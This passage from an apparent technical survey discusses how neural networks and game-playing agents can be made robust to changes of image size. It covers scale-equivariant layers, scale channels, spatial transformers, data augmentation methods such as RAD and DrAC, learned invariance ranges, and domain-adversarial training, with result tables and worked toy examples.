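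Cityscapes is a set of street scenes in which a network has to label every pixel. Worrall and Welling's networks scored 63.5 on it when they combined levels and 64.8 when they did not, while two ordinary networks scored 45.7 and 50.0. Worrall and Welling warn that the ordinary networks were small and that other researchers had published better results.

The spacing of the weights limits this layer to factors of two. Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, remove the restriction by building each filter from a fixed set of smooth patterns:

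filter = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + w₃ψ₃ + …

The program calculates every pattern ψ in advance at each size the designer wants, including sizes between the powers of two. Training sets only the numbers w, which all the sizes share. On small images of digits, one pass through the training data took 3.8 seconds, the same as an ordinary network, while methods that resize images or filters during training took 13.5 to 25.4 seconds.

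Sosnovik and colleagues measured an equivariance error slightly above 6% in networks with 50 layers, although the error grew when they shrank the image by more than a factor of 16. On STL-10, a set of photographs with only 8,000 labelled training images, their best network had a classification error of 8.5%, compared with 11.5% for the ordinary network. A version whose filters combined neighbouring sizes did worse than the ordinary network, at 14.1%, which they blame on the cut-off ends of the size range. The best network kept only the highest response across sizes at several points in the network. Discarding orientation early had hurt performance on the rotated digits, so how much information a network should keep about a transformation seems to depend on the task.

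Neither of these studies tested networks on sizes missing from the training data. In Sosnovik and colleagues' digit experiment, for example, the training and test digits both ranged from 0.3 to 1 times the original size.

### Scale channels and unseen sizes

Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, did run that test. They resize the image instead of the filters and give each resized copy to the same small network, forming one scale channel per copy. All the channels use a window of the same size around the centre, so they cover only the middle of an enlarged copy, in fine detail, but all of a shrunken copy, coarsely. The program then takes the average or maximum of the channels' scores for each label.

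The main networks have 17 channels, which cover a sixteenfold range of sizes. Each channel's scale is about 1.19 times the previous one's, so four steps double the scale. When a digit doubles in size, each channel therefore computes roughly what the channel four places away computed before. The average across the channels stays nearly the same as long as the channels at the ends contribute little.

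Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks on digits of a single size and tested them on digits from half to eight times the standard size. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over networks trained at size 1, 2 or 4.

| Network | Test sizes ½ to 1 | Test sizes 1 to 4 | Test sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 42.5 | 61.7 | 40.2 |
| Channels joined by a fully connected layer | 35.2 | 59.0 | 36.6 |
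| Channels that search the whole picture | 94.4 | 97.6 | 73.7 |
| Channels with a central window, average | 99.0 | 99.3 | 94.7 |
| Channels with a central window, maximum | 99.1 | 99.3 | 93.2 |

Even when trained only on digits of size 1, the averaging network labelled 99.2% of digits correctly across sizes from ½ to 4. Above size 4, parts of some digits lie outside the picture, and no network can recover them.

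The second row shows that sharing weights across sizes is not enough. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each channel, and training at one size barely constrains the weights for channels that matter only at other sizes. Flattening causes the same problem with position. Adding channels made this network worse when the training digits were all the same size.

The network that searches the whole picture fails for another reason. In an enlarged copy, its window passes over many fragments of the digit, and a fragment can produce a strong response for the wrong label. A small digit does not create these fragments, so the network processes large and small digits differently.

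Scale invariance is harder to achieve on photographs than on digits. Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide and tightly cropped around their objects. At half size, accuracy was about 40% for an ordinary network and above 70% for one with scale channels. At double size, the figures were about 30% and 50%. Even the networks with scale channels fell well short of invariance because of lost detail and missing borders.

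*Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces* (Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues, 2021) replaced the blurring with other ways of simplifying an image, and its networks also handled unseen sizes far better than an ordinary one. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) compared four networks and found that those with smaller equivariance errors were generally more accurate, which is some evidence that the symmetry itself produces the gain.

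### Learning to straighten the picture

A spatial transformer is designed to undo a change of size before the picture reaches the main network. A small localization network estimates how the object is shifted, turned and scaled, and the transformer then resamples the picture to reverse it. If the estimate is right, a digit drawn at double size reaches the main network at its usual size.

A spatial transformer uses a localization network to estimate an object's position and size, then rescales the object before classifying it. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, point out that this design does not build in any invariance and that the estimates may be wrong. For the transformer to handle unseen sizes, its size estimate would have to double whenever the object's size doubles. But the localization network is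 itself trained, and nothing in an ordinary network's design ensures that its estimates stay correct beyond the sizes in its training data. If an object is twice the usual size and the network estimates 1.5 times, the classifier receives an object a third too large.

Some designers apply the correction to feature maps deeper in the network instead of to the picture. Finnveden and colleagues show that this generally cannot produce invariance to size or rotation, even if the network estimates the transformation perfectly. One reason is that a transformation can move a response to a different map. If one map responds to the letter W and another to M, turning a W upside down produces a response in the M map, and rotating both maps back does not move that response to the W map.

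Changes of size create another problem. As an earlier section showed, the filter for a two-pixel ball gives a single peak at that ball but two weaker peaks at a ball four pixels wide. Shrinking the second feature map cannot reliably restore the single peak, because the filter's two positive weights never cover the whole larger ball. In general, only shifts are free of these problems. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) gives the full proof.

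In experiments on digits, house numbers and plankton, Finnveden and colleagues found that spatial transformers applied to feature maps compensated less well for rotation and scaling than those applied to the input image. A better design uses deeper features to estimate the transformation but applies the correction to the original image. Their argument also covers spatial pyramid pooling, which divides feature maps into a fixed number of regions. This lets the network accept images of any size, but it does not make the features inside the regions match across scales.

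### Agents with symmetric weights

An agent's network needs a further step, because its outputs are actions and some of them change places when the picture changes. Suppose a layer in the paddle game receives two numbers, u for how far the ball is above the paddle and d for how far it is below, one of which is always zero. The mirror rule holds if the layer computes

score for "up" = a × u + b × d
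score for "down" = b × u + a × d.

Swapping u and d swaps the two scores, whatever the values of a and b. This layer has two weights, where an unrestricted layer would have four. Anything the agent learns from a ball above the paddle immediately applies to a ball below it.

Deriving such restrictions by hand is tedious for larger networks. Van der Pol and colleagues give a numerical method that constructs the layers from a list of the symmetries. The symmetric networks learned faster than ordinary ones on Cartpole and a grid world, as in Pong.

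Their agents have built-in symmetry under reflections or rotations, but not under changes of size. The scale-equivariant networks in this section label images or parts of images rather than choose actions, so the case for putting scale symmetry into an agent's weights rests on results from image recognition. The closest tests on agents used dimensionless policies, which obtain the symmetry by converting the policy's inputs and outputs.

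Image zoom seems the most promising use. A zoom enlarges the whole screen around one point, which fits the design of the scale channels, and it leaves directional actions unchanged. But the digits in Jansson and Lindeberg's tests were alone and centred, while a game has several objects in different places. Jansson and Lindeberg also describe a local version of the method, which compares sizes separately around each point in the image. If that version discarded the size of every object, the agent could not distinguish an 8-pixel paddle from a 16-pixel one, and the right action can depend on that difference. An equivariant network avoids this problem by passing size information to its last layers.

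### When the assumed symmetry is false

CIFAR-10 photographs are not symmetric under rotation, since trucks and horses normally appear upright. Cohen and Welling nevertheless reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46% by building in quarter turns and mirror flips. This probably helped partly because edges and textures occur in every orientation, even if whole objects don't. Treating whole objects as if they did also does little harm in this task, because rotating an object does not change its correct label.

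A false symmetry is more harmful when it equates two observations that need different responses. In the platform game of the previous section, the level doubled in size while the speeds and gravity stayed the same, so the agent had to jump closer to the gap than before. Suppose the character doubles in size too. A network that is invariant to enlargement and receives a single frame must treat the large level as a copy of the small one, so the agent would jump 3 metres before the edge and fall into the gap. If the network receives several frames, the input is no longer an exact enlargement, because the character still moves the same number of pixels per frame. The built-in symmetry then no longer forces the wrong action, though it still does not provide the right one.

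Chang and colleagues, whose bound on the harm from a false symmetry appeared in the first section, propose using the symmetry only where it holds. Their agent trains two predictors of what happens in the next step, one that must obey the symmetry and one that is unrestricted. In their example of a rotated scene with one obstacle left in place, the symmetric predictor would predict a free path, while the unrestricted one could learn to predict the collision. Where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent learns with an ordinary update, and elsewhere it uses the symmetric one.

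In control tasks where the agent received the state directly rather than as an image, this method kept the faster learning of symmetric agents and outperformed both strictly and approximately symmetric ones as the symmetry broke down. It would be less useful for zero-shot rescaling, because an agent that has never played the larger game has no experience of it to train the unrestricted predictor. A disagreement might then reflect only that predictor's lack of training on the larger game.

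Removing information about size can also reduce performance on the original task. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) reports this for a program that draws random samples from probability distributions. The scale-equivariant version generalized better than the ordinary version to altered families of distributions but did somewhat worse on the family it was trained on. The suggested explanation is that the ordinary version had learned the typical scale of the training family, which improved its results on that family but hurt them on others. A game-playing agent could face the same trade-off if size is a reliable clue in its training levels.

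### Structure or more data

Designers can also leave the network unrestricted and train it on more varied data. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) examines whether built-in symmetry still helps as data and computation grow. The experiments above partly answer this question, because several also included training on transformed copies of the data or on a range of sizes. The table compares the error rates.

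| Test | Training data | Ordinary network | Network with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original images | 9.45% | 6.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | flips and small shifts added | 5.61% | 4.94% |
| Digits at 0.3 to 1 times original size | original set | 2.56% | 2.08% |
| Digits at 0.3 to 1 times original size | resized copies added | 1.96% | 1.76% |
| Digits at sizes 1 to 4 | sizes 1 to 4 | 0.91% | 0.60% |
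| Digits at sizes 4 to 8 | sizes 1 to 4 | 26.0% | 3.5% |

More varied training removes much of the advantage on CIFAR-10 and on the digits from 0.3 to 1 times the original size. In the last two rows, which come from the same pair of networks, training on sizes from 1 to 4 nearly closes the gap within that range, but outside it the ordinary network makes about seven times as many errors. So training data can replace built-in symmetry for the sizes it covers, at least on these small problems, but helps much less beyond them.

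*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how a network's output changes under very small transformations. It finds that model size, the amount of data and the training method can affect equivariance more than the architecture does. Even networks designed for equivariance lose some of it at their rectifiers and similar steps, which create detail too fine for the pixel grid, the same effect that made blurring ineffective in Azulay and Weiss's example. The paper concludes that designers can be more selective about building in symmetry, especially where a task needs it only approximately.

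The same study found that every type of model was less equivariant on test images and unusual images than on its training images. This fits the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts that Shifman and Weiss found even in models trained on very large datasets.

A simulator can easily redraw the same game at any resolution, so an ordinary game-playing network may handle image zoom nearly as well as a symmetric one if its training covers every size it will encounter. Built-in symmetry is more useful when the future sizes are unknown or when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot. Neither built-in symmetry nor training on magnified images is safe when the board grows but its cells stay the same size. The larger board is not a magnified copy of the smaller one, so training on magnified copies would teach the network the same false symmetry that the special layers build in.

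## Augmented data and invariances learned from data

Training a network on resized copies of its data can make it less sensitive to size without special layers. In the jumping game, random placement similarly reduced sensitivity to position, raising the success rate on new versions from 2.8% to 99.8%. Unlike built-in symmetry, data augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance for pictures outside the training set. The designer must also choose transformations that leave the right answer unchanged.

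### What augmentation optimizes

Ordinary training adjusts a network f to make its average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training pictures, y₁ to yₙ are the correct answers, and ℓ measures how wrong an output is. Augmentation replaces the loss on each picture with its average over a set of transformations T:

(1/n) × Σ [average over T of ℓ(f(Txᵢ), yᵢ)].

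The answer yᵢ is the same for every T, so the formula treats the transformation as irrelevant to the task whether or not it is. In practice, the program applies a few randomly chosen transformations at each step instead of computing the full average.

A low augmented loss means that the network f answers correctly on transformed copies of its training pictures, but f(Tx) may still differ from f(x) for other pictures. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2020) proves that training yields an invariant function in one special case, a linear model with a strictly convex loss. Suppose the model is f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b, the only training example is (3, 1) with a target of 8, and T swaps the two numbers. The copy (1, 3) then also has a target of 8. Only w₁ = w₂ = 2 fits both, and that function ignores the order of any two numbers. A deep network is more flexible, so it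 can output 8 for (3, 1) and (1, 3) and still give unrelated answers for (5, 2) and (2, 5).

Lyle and colleagues demonstrate the problem using fully connected networks and two sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained each network on one set, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much its outputs varied across the four orientations of a picture. The outputs varied little on new pictures of the kind the network had trained on. But as the digit network became more consistent on digits, it became less consistent on rotated clothing. Results on unfamiliar pictures also differed much more between random seeds, as expected if training doesn't determine how the network behaves on them.

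Zhou and colleagues found that a learned invariance transfers poorly between classes, and here it failed to transfer between datasets. So an agent trained on resized copies of one game would probably need to train on resized copies of the next game too.

A program can enforce the invariance by averaging the network's outputs over all the transformations. With quarter turns the result is exactly invariant, because turning the picture only changes the order of the four outputs in the average. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging whenever the network is in use, even if it was trained with ordinary augmentation. With a convex loss, this cannot make the average loss worse. If the right output is 10 and the network gives 8 for one orientation and 12 for another, the squared error is 4 each time, but the outputs average to 10. Averaging requires one pass through the network per transformation.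 In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, exact averaging during training led to overfitting, and networks trained with approximate averages came to depend on them, and their individual outputs got worse.

Averaging works less well for size than for rotation, because repeated enlargement never returns a picture to its original size. Suppose the program averages over copies from half to twice the size of the picture it receives. For the original picture, the copies range from ½ to 2 times the original size. For a picture twice as large, they range from 1 to 4 times the original size, so the two averages can differ.

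### Transforming an agent's frames

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested ten image transformations on game-playing and control agents. Their method, RAD, transforms frames before they enter the network and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

The program has to apply the same transformation to every frame in a stack. Suppose a ball appears at columns 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four successive frames. Shifting the frames by 0, 3, −2 and 1 pixels would put the ball at 10, 15, 12 and 17, so it would appear to move backward between the second and third frames. Shifting them all by 3 pixels puts it at 13, 15, 17 and 19, which preserves its speed of 2 pixels per frame.

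Random cropping was the most effective transformation in a simulated walking task. A crop both hides the border of the picture and shifts what remains, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately. The shifts produced the benefit, and hiding the border did little. In some tasks, placing the picture at random in a frame two pixels larger in each direction was enough. The agents faced the same task in training and testing, so the experiments measured how fast they learned, not how well they generalized.

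Procgen does test generalization. The table gives scores on new levels after training on 200 levels with PPO, averaged over three runs.

| Transformation | Bigfish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Black patch over part of the picture | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Coloured patch | 3.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Left-right flip | 3.5 | 20.7 | 5.4 |
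| Greyscale | 2.1 | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| Random change of colours | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Quarter turns | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

Cropping raised the Bigfish score by 56%, while random convolution, which alters the picture's colours by passing it through a layer with random weights, cut it by more than two-thirds. In Jumper, no augmentation improved on ordinary training. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the new levels' different layouts, which transforming the old pictures cannot produce. In a modified version of the platform game CoinRun, where the new levels had unfamiliar backgrounds and characters, colour transformations helped more than cropping. These results suggest that augmentation works best when it varies what will differ in the test.

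By that standard, none of the ten transformations prepares an agent for a change of size. The crop cuts a smaller picture out of a larger one but doesn't enlarge it, whereas the random crops used to train ImageNet classifiers are enlarged. A designer could add a transformation that shrinks all four frames by the same random factor and places them at the same random position on a black background, which would leave directional actions unchanged.

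Laskin and colleagues tried random scaling on agents that receive positions and speeds as numbers, multiplying these inputs by random factors during training. Agents trained this way scored higher than ordinary ones in all six control tasks, although the differences were tiny in some tasks and the runs varied widely in others. The tasks themselves kept their original size, and multiplying the inputs does not reproduce a real change of scale. For example, a pendulum twice as long passes through the same angles as before, but random scaling changes those angles. Laskin and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the agent robust to noise in its inputs.

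### How transformed frames distort learning

Some of the harm in the table may come from the way RAD interacts with PPO. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then improves the policy in several steps on that batch. Since the policy changes along the way, PPO weights each recorded action a in frame s by the ratio

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

PPO multiplies the probability ratio π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average choice. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that RAD changes only the numerator, to π_new(a | Ts).

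Before the first update, the old and new policies are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities for an action should be 1. But if the network gives "up" a probability of 0.8 in the original frame and 0.2 in a recoloured copy, the ratio is 0.25, and the action counts for a quarter of what it should. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5, the ratio is 50. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by a limited version of the ratio, kept between, say, 0.8 and 1.2, then uses the smaller product. With an advantage of −1, the products are −50 and −1.2, so PPO uses −50 and the limit has no effect.

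The remedy of Raileanu and colleagues, DrAC, computes PPO's objective on the original frames only. It uses the transformed frames in two penalties:

J = J_PPO − α × (G_π + G_V),
G_π = KL[π(a | s), π(a | Ts)],
G_V = (V(s) − V(Ts))².

V is the network's estimate of future reward, α sets the strength of the penalties, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the policy gives "up" and "down" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the original frame, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the copy, G_π is about 0.83. If the copy's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, G_π is about 0.03. DrQ (Kostrikov et al., 2020) is a related method that uses random shifts only for the value estimates.

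Raileanu and colleagues tested several variants on all 16 Procgen games with ten seeds each. The table gives average scores as a percentage of ordinary PPO's. "Best" means the most effective transformation for each game.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, best transformation | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best transformation | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 118 | 127 |
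| DrAC, value penalty only | 108 | 115 |
| DrAC, crop in every game | 113 | 133 |
| DrAC, random choice of transformation | 100 | 103 |
| DrAC, automatic choice | 119 | 140 |

With a well-chosen transformation, most of the gain on new levels comes from augmentation, and the penalties add 7 points. The penalties matter more when the transformation is a poor match for the game. With greyscale and random convolutions in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD did much worse than PPO without augmentation, while DrAC did about as well as PPO or better. The low StarPilot score for random convolutions in the earlier table may therefore be due more to the distorted update than to any need for the original colours.

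To choose a transformation automatically, the program takes each one's recent average score, adds a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and picks the highest total. This works when the training levels resemble the test levels. It would not discover that an agent needs to handle larger screens, because the scores come from training episodes, in which the screen is never larger.

The penalties also reduce sensitivity but don't remove it. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the background in frames from training levels and measured how much the action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice of augmentation.

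Both penalties assume that V(s) = V(Ts) and π(a | s) = π(a | Ts), a condition that *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states when describing DrAC. Turning the paddle game upside down violates the second equation, because the right policy is equivariant under that flip rather than invariant. The policy penalty still pushes the policies for the original and flipped states together. A correct version would swap the probabilities of "up" and "down" in the flipped state's policy before comparing the two policies.

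### Randomizing the game itself

A designer who controls the simulator can change the game instead of the picture, for example by randomly choosing a new court height, paddle length, ball speed or resolution at the start of each episode. Researchers call this domain randomization and have used it to train policies in simulation for use on physical robots. Raileanu and colleagues classify it as a kind of data augmentation, but note that a simulator is not always available.

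Randomizing the simulator produces new episodes with their own actions and rewards, whereas an augmented picture keeps those of the original. This matters for rescaling because the correct action can change with the size of the board. On the board from the first section, a ball in row 8 requires "down" with 10 rows and "up" with 20, so a program that only drew ten more rows above the recorded picture would attach the wrong action to the larger board. In a simulated episode on the larger board, an agent that moves down loses the point and can learn from the loss. Domain randomization can therefore cover proportion changes, grid enlargements and physical rescaling as well as image zoom.

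The agent still needs to tell the versions apart in such a conflict state. If a cropped view hides the board's height, training favours the move that suits the more common board.

The way the program draws sizes also affects how often the agent practices on small courts. If it draws court heights evenly between 40 and 160 pixels, only a third of the courts are smaller than the original 80. Drawing the logarithm of the height evenly gives as many courts between 40 and 80 as between 80 and 160, which treats halving and doubling alike. Either way, the agent gets no practice at 320 pixels. The designer should also exclude versions that no policy can win, such as a platform level whose gap is wider than the longest jump, because they use up training time without showing the agent what to do.

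### Learning the range of transformations

All these methods leave the designer to decide how far to shift, turn or resize. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, propose a method called Augerino that learns the range together with the network's weights. For rotation, it draws a number ε between −1 and 1 and turns the picture by θ × ε, so the angles lie between −θ and θ. Training adjusts both θ and the weights w to minimize

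average over ε of ℓ(f_w(picture turned by θε), y) − λθ².

The second term rewards wider ranges, and λ sets its strength. When the network is used, the program averages the network's predictions over several random rotations from the learned range. The full method has a separate range for each of six transformations, including horizontal and vertical scaling.

The task of telling 6 from 9 shows why the range of rotations needs a limit. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of upright 6s and 9s, and a 9 is exactly a 6 turned upside down. Some turned 6s match turned 9s, but only when the range exceeds 90 degrees. For example, a 6 turned 100 degrees clockwise is the same picture as a 9 turned 80 degrees anticlockwise, so the network receives one picture with two labels. On such pictures, the network minimises its loss by giving each label a probability of one half, which results in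 a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of such pictures is 2 − 180/θ, where θ is the range in degrees. The last two columns add the reward for wide ranges, calculated in radians.

| Range in each direction | Ambiguous pictures | Lowest possible loss | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0% | 0 | −0.006 | −0.06 |
| 90° | 0% | 0 | −0.025 | −0.25 |
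| 120° | 50% | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| 180° | 100% | 0.69 | 0.59 | −0.29 |

The loss alone is the same for every range up to 90 degrees, so minimizing it does not favor a wider range. Adding a small reward for wider ranges, with λ = 0.01, makes 90 degrees the best range. With λ = 0.1, full rotation has the lowest total even though it makes the digits indistinguishable. Training that started with a narrow range would still stop at 90 degrees, because the total rises just beyond that point.

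Benton and colleagues use the 6 and the 9 only as an illustration, but they trained a network on a comparable task with pictures of two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. Each picture was within 45 degrees of either upright or upside down, and the label depended on both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees whether its starting range was too wide or too narrow. In another test, the label was the angle by which a photograph of a face had been rotated, so any invariance to rotation would be harmful. The learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree. A network with built-in invariance to all rotations failed both tasks.

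On CIFAR-10 photographs, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% with a standard set of augmentations and 90.6% without augmentation. To get that result, it averaged over four transformed copies of each picture during training. With one copy it reached 92.2%, slightly below the standard set, so learning the range of transformations does not by itself explain the advantage.

### Why the marginal likelihood can favour invariance

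Ordinary training loss never favours invariance for its own sake, because an invariant network is a restricted network. Whatever it can fit, an unrestricted one can fit too. Bayesian statistics offers a different criterion, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the training labels before it has learned from them. It averages over all possible weights, including those that fit badly:

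p(D | η) = ∫ p(D | w, η) p(w) dw.

D is the training data, w stands for the weights, p(w) is the probability of each setting of the weights before training, and η sets the amount of invariance.

A small example shows how the marginal likelihood can be higher for a model with the right restriction. A game has two kinds of object, each drawn at two sizes, and the network must label each of the four pictures "avoid" or "collect". An unrestricted model can label them in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and a size-invariant one in 2² = 4. Suppose each model initially assigns equal probability to all its labellings. If the correct labels depend only on the kind of object, their probability is 1/16 under the unrestricted model and 1/4 under the invariant one. Both would reach zero loss after training, but the invariant model has four times the marginal likelihood. If the correct labels depend on size, their probability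 under the invariant model is zero, so the unrestricted model has the higher marginal likelihood.

If the training set contains only the two small pictures, each model gives their labels a probability of 1/4, so the marginal likelihood no longer favours either model. In this example, data from a single size contain no evidence about whether size matters.

In 2018, van der Wilk and colleagues used this criterion to learn invariances in Gaussian processes, a family of models for which the calculation is manageable. For neural networks, the integral runs over every weight and cannot practically be computed exactly. *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (van der Ouderaa and van der Wilk, 2022) instead maximizes a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, using networks with one hidden layer. On digits rotated by any angle, the method learned a range of 179 degrees in each direction, almost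 a full rotation.

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, extend the approach to deep networks with a method called LILA. It approximates the integral from the height and width of its peak:

log p(D | η) ≈ log p(D | w\*, η) + log p(w\*) − ½ log |H/2π|,

where w\* is the current setting of the weights and H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from it. A narrow peak means that only a few settings fit the data, which lowers the marginal likelihood. With a single weight, a peak half as wide has four times the curvature. This lowers the last term by ½ ln 4, or about 0.69, and so halves the estimate.

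H has a row and a column for every weight. For the fully connected layer of the 2015 Atari network alone, it would have about 2.6 trillion entries. Immer and colleagues approximate each layer's part of H by combining two smaller tables, which for this layer would have about 10 million entries in total. Averaging over 20 transformed copies takes roughly 20 times the computation and memory of using one.

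Immer and colleagues compared LILA with Augerino and with a network without learned invariance. They used several versions of three image datasets, including some with randomly scaled images. Each figure is the average accuracy over three seeds.

| Pictures and network | No learned invariance | Augerino | LILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled digits, fully connected | 97.1% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Scaled clothing, convolutional | 83.7% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
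| Scaled CIFAR-10, ResNet | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10, ResNet | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |

They criticize Augerino because its reward for wide ranges depends on how the designer expresses the range, and because choosing λ may require separate validation data. In the digit example, measuring θ in degrees instead of radians would multiply the reward by about 3,300, and full rotation would score best even with λ = 0.01. But Benton and colleagues found that λ made little difference in their experiments, so how much this matters probably depends on the dataset.

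LILA also had trouble with scale. On the scaled CIFAR-10 pictures, it sometimes learned invariance to shifts instead. Immer and colleagues suspect this happened because it used independent ranges for width and height, while the pictures had been scaled equally in both directions. Independent ranges also produce stretched pictures, for example one and a half times as wide and two-thirds as high. For an image zoom, a designer should use a single range for both directions.

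Augerino was tested on images and molecules, and the two marginal-likelihood methods on image classification. None of these experiments trained an agent. Training one would complicate calculating the marginal likelihood, which assumes a fixed set of labelled examples, because an agent's experience and value estimates keep changing as it learns. DrAC comes closest to learning invariances for an agent, since it chooses augmentations automatically, but it selects them from a fixed list and does not learn how far a transformation should go.

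### Too much invariance

The opposite error is excessive invariance, in which a network ignores a change that alters the right answer. In the game Bigfish, for example, the player eats smaller fish and has to avoid larger ones. Enlarging the whole screen doesn't change which fish are safe to eat, but enlarging a single fish can make it dangerous. An agent trained to treat every fish the same at any size could not tell which ones to eat.

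Augmentation can directly train an agent to make this error. Suppose the ball will arrive 3 pixels above the centre of an 8-pixel paddle. The paddle extends 4 pixels either side of its centre, so the recorded action is "stay". A designer who wants the agent to tolerate different paddles redraws the frame with paddle lengths sampled uniformly between 4 and 12 pixels and keeps the action. Any paddle shorter than 6 pixels would miss the ball, so a quarter of the copies have the wrong action. DrAC would not correct this, because its penalties compare the network's outputs on the two frames without checking the action's reward in the second. Simulating an episode with the short paddle would reveal the error, because staying would lose the point.

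Learning the range protects the agent only if the training data contain conflicting examples. In the digit example, the 9s stopped the range from growing past 90 degrees. If the training set had 6s and other digits but no 9s, Augerino could rotate the 6s all the way round without raising its loss much. Similarly, an agent trained on a single small board has seen no larger board on which the best action differs. Augerino's bias toward wide ranges would then amount to assuming that size is irrelevant, which is correct for a zoomed image but not for an enlarged grid.

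Excessive invariance is also easy to miss in testing. The usual test transforms the input, treats the original answer as still correct and counts the errors, so a network that ignores too much gets a perfect score. A better test adds pairs in which the answer should change. In the paddle game, halving the whole picture puts the ball 1.5 pixels above the centre of a 4-pixel paddle, and "stay" is still right. Halving only the paddle leaves the ball 3 pixels above the centre, so the agent has to move up. If the agent stays in both cases, it has learned to ignore the paddle's length. If it moves in both, it is probably still measuring the paddle in pixels.

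## Separating domain-specific features from task features

Data augmentation requires the designer to specify the transformation in advance, and a wrong choice can teach an agent to ignore something it needs, such as the length of the paddle. Other methods start from examples of several versions of a task, called domains, and try to find which features only identify the domain and which determine the right action. A domain might be the photographs from one camera, one level of a game, or a game at one size. The part of the network that turns a picture into features is called the encoder.

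### Hiding the domain from a second network

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach two smaller networks to the encoder. A label predictor learns the task, and a domain classifier learns to name the domain from the same features. Their system, DANN, is built around the quantity

E = L_task − λ × L_domain,

where L_task is the label predictor's average error, L_domain is the domain classifier's, and λ sets the importance of hiding the domain. Training adjusts the encoder and the label predictor to make E small, and the domain classifier to make it large. The encoder therefore comes to favour features that help with the task but do not help to name the domain.

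Both adjustments can happen in one pass. Training normally works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the error. DANN inserts a layer between the encoder and the domain classifier that passes features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back. The same error then trains the domain classifier to identify the domain and the encoder to produce features that make the domain harder to identify.

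DANN must train on both labelled pictures from a source domain and unlabelled pictures from a target domain, so its results do not measure zero-shot generalization. In one test, the source was plain handwritten digits and the target was the same kind of digits blended into colour photographs. An ordinary network labelled 52% of the target digits correctly, DANN 77%, and a network trained on labelled target digits 96%. When the target was photographed house numbers, DANN did no better than the ordinary network, which labelled about 25% correctly. In the jumping game, as an earlier section described, adversarial training hid which version of the game was being played but did not help the agent on new versions.

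### When hiding the domain forces errors

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which hiding which domain an input came from ruins a solvable task. The source inputs are numbers from −1 to 0, and the right answer is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. The target inputs are numbers from 1 to 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. Answering 1 only for numbers between −½ and 1½ solves both domains.

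Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the correct answer for a feature of 0.8 is 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The answers are opposite at every other value too, so the error rates in the two domains add up to 1, and a model that makes no errors on the source gets every target input wrong.

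When domains differ in size, hiding the domain can be harmless or harmful. If the jumping game comes in two sizes, an encoder that divides the distance by the rectangle's width removes the screen size from the features and still preserves the answer, since the right distance is 3.6 widths on both screens. But if all distances are equally common, an encoder that also reverses their order on the large screen, giving far obstacles the features of near ones, hides the size just as well. Without labels from the large screen, E cannot penalize the reversal, so DANN's objective does not favor the first encoder over the second.

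On an enlarged board, the agent may need a feature that also reveals the board's size. In the paddle game with 10 rows, the ball is never 12 rows from the upper wall, but on a board with 20 rows it can be, as when it is in row 8. This distance determines whether the paddle should move up or down. An encoder that removes every trace of the board's size must also remove this distance.

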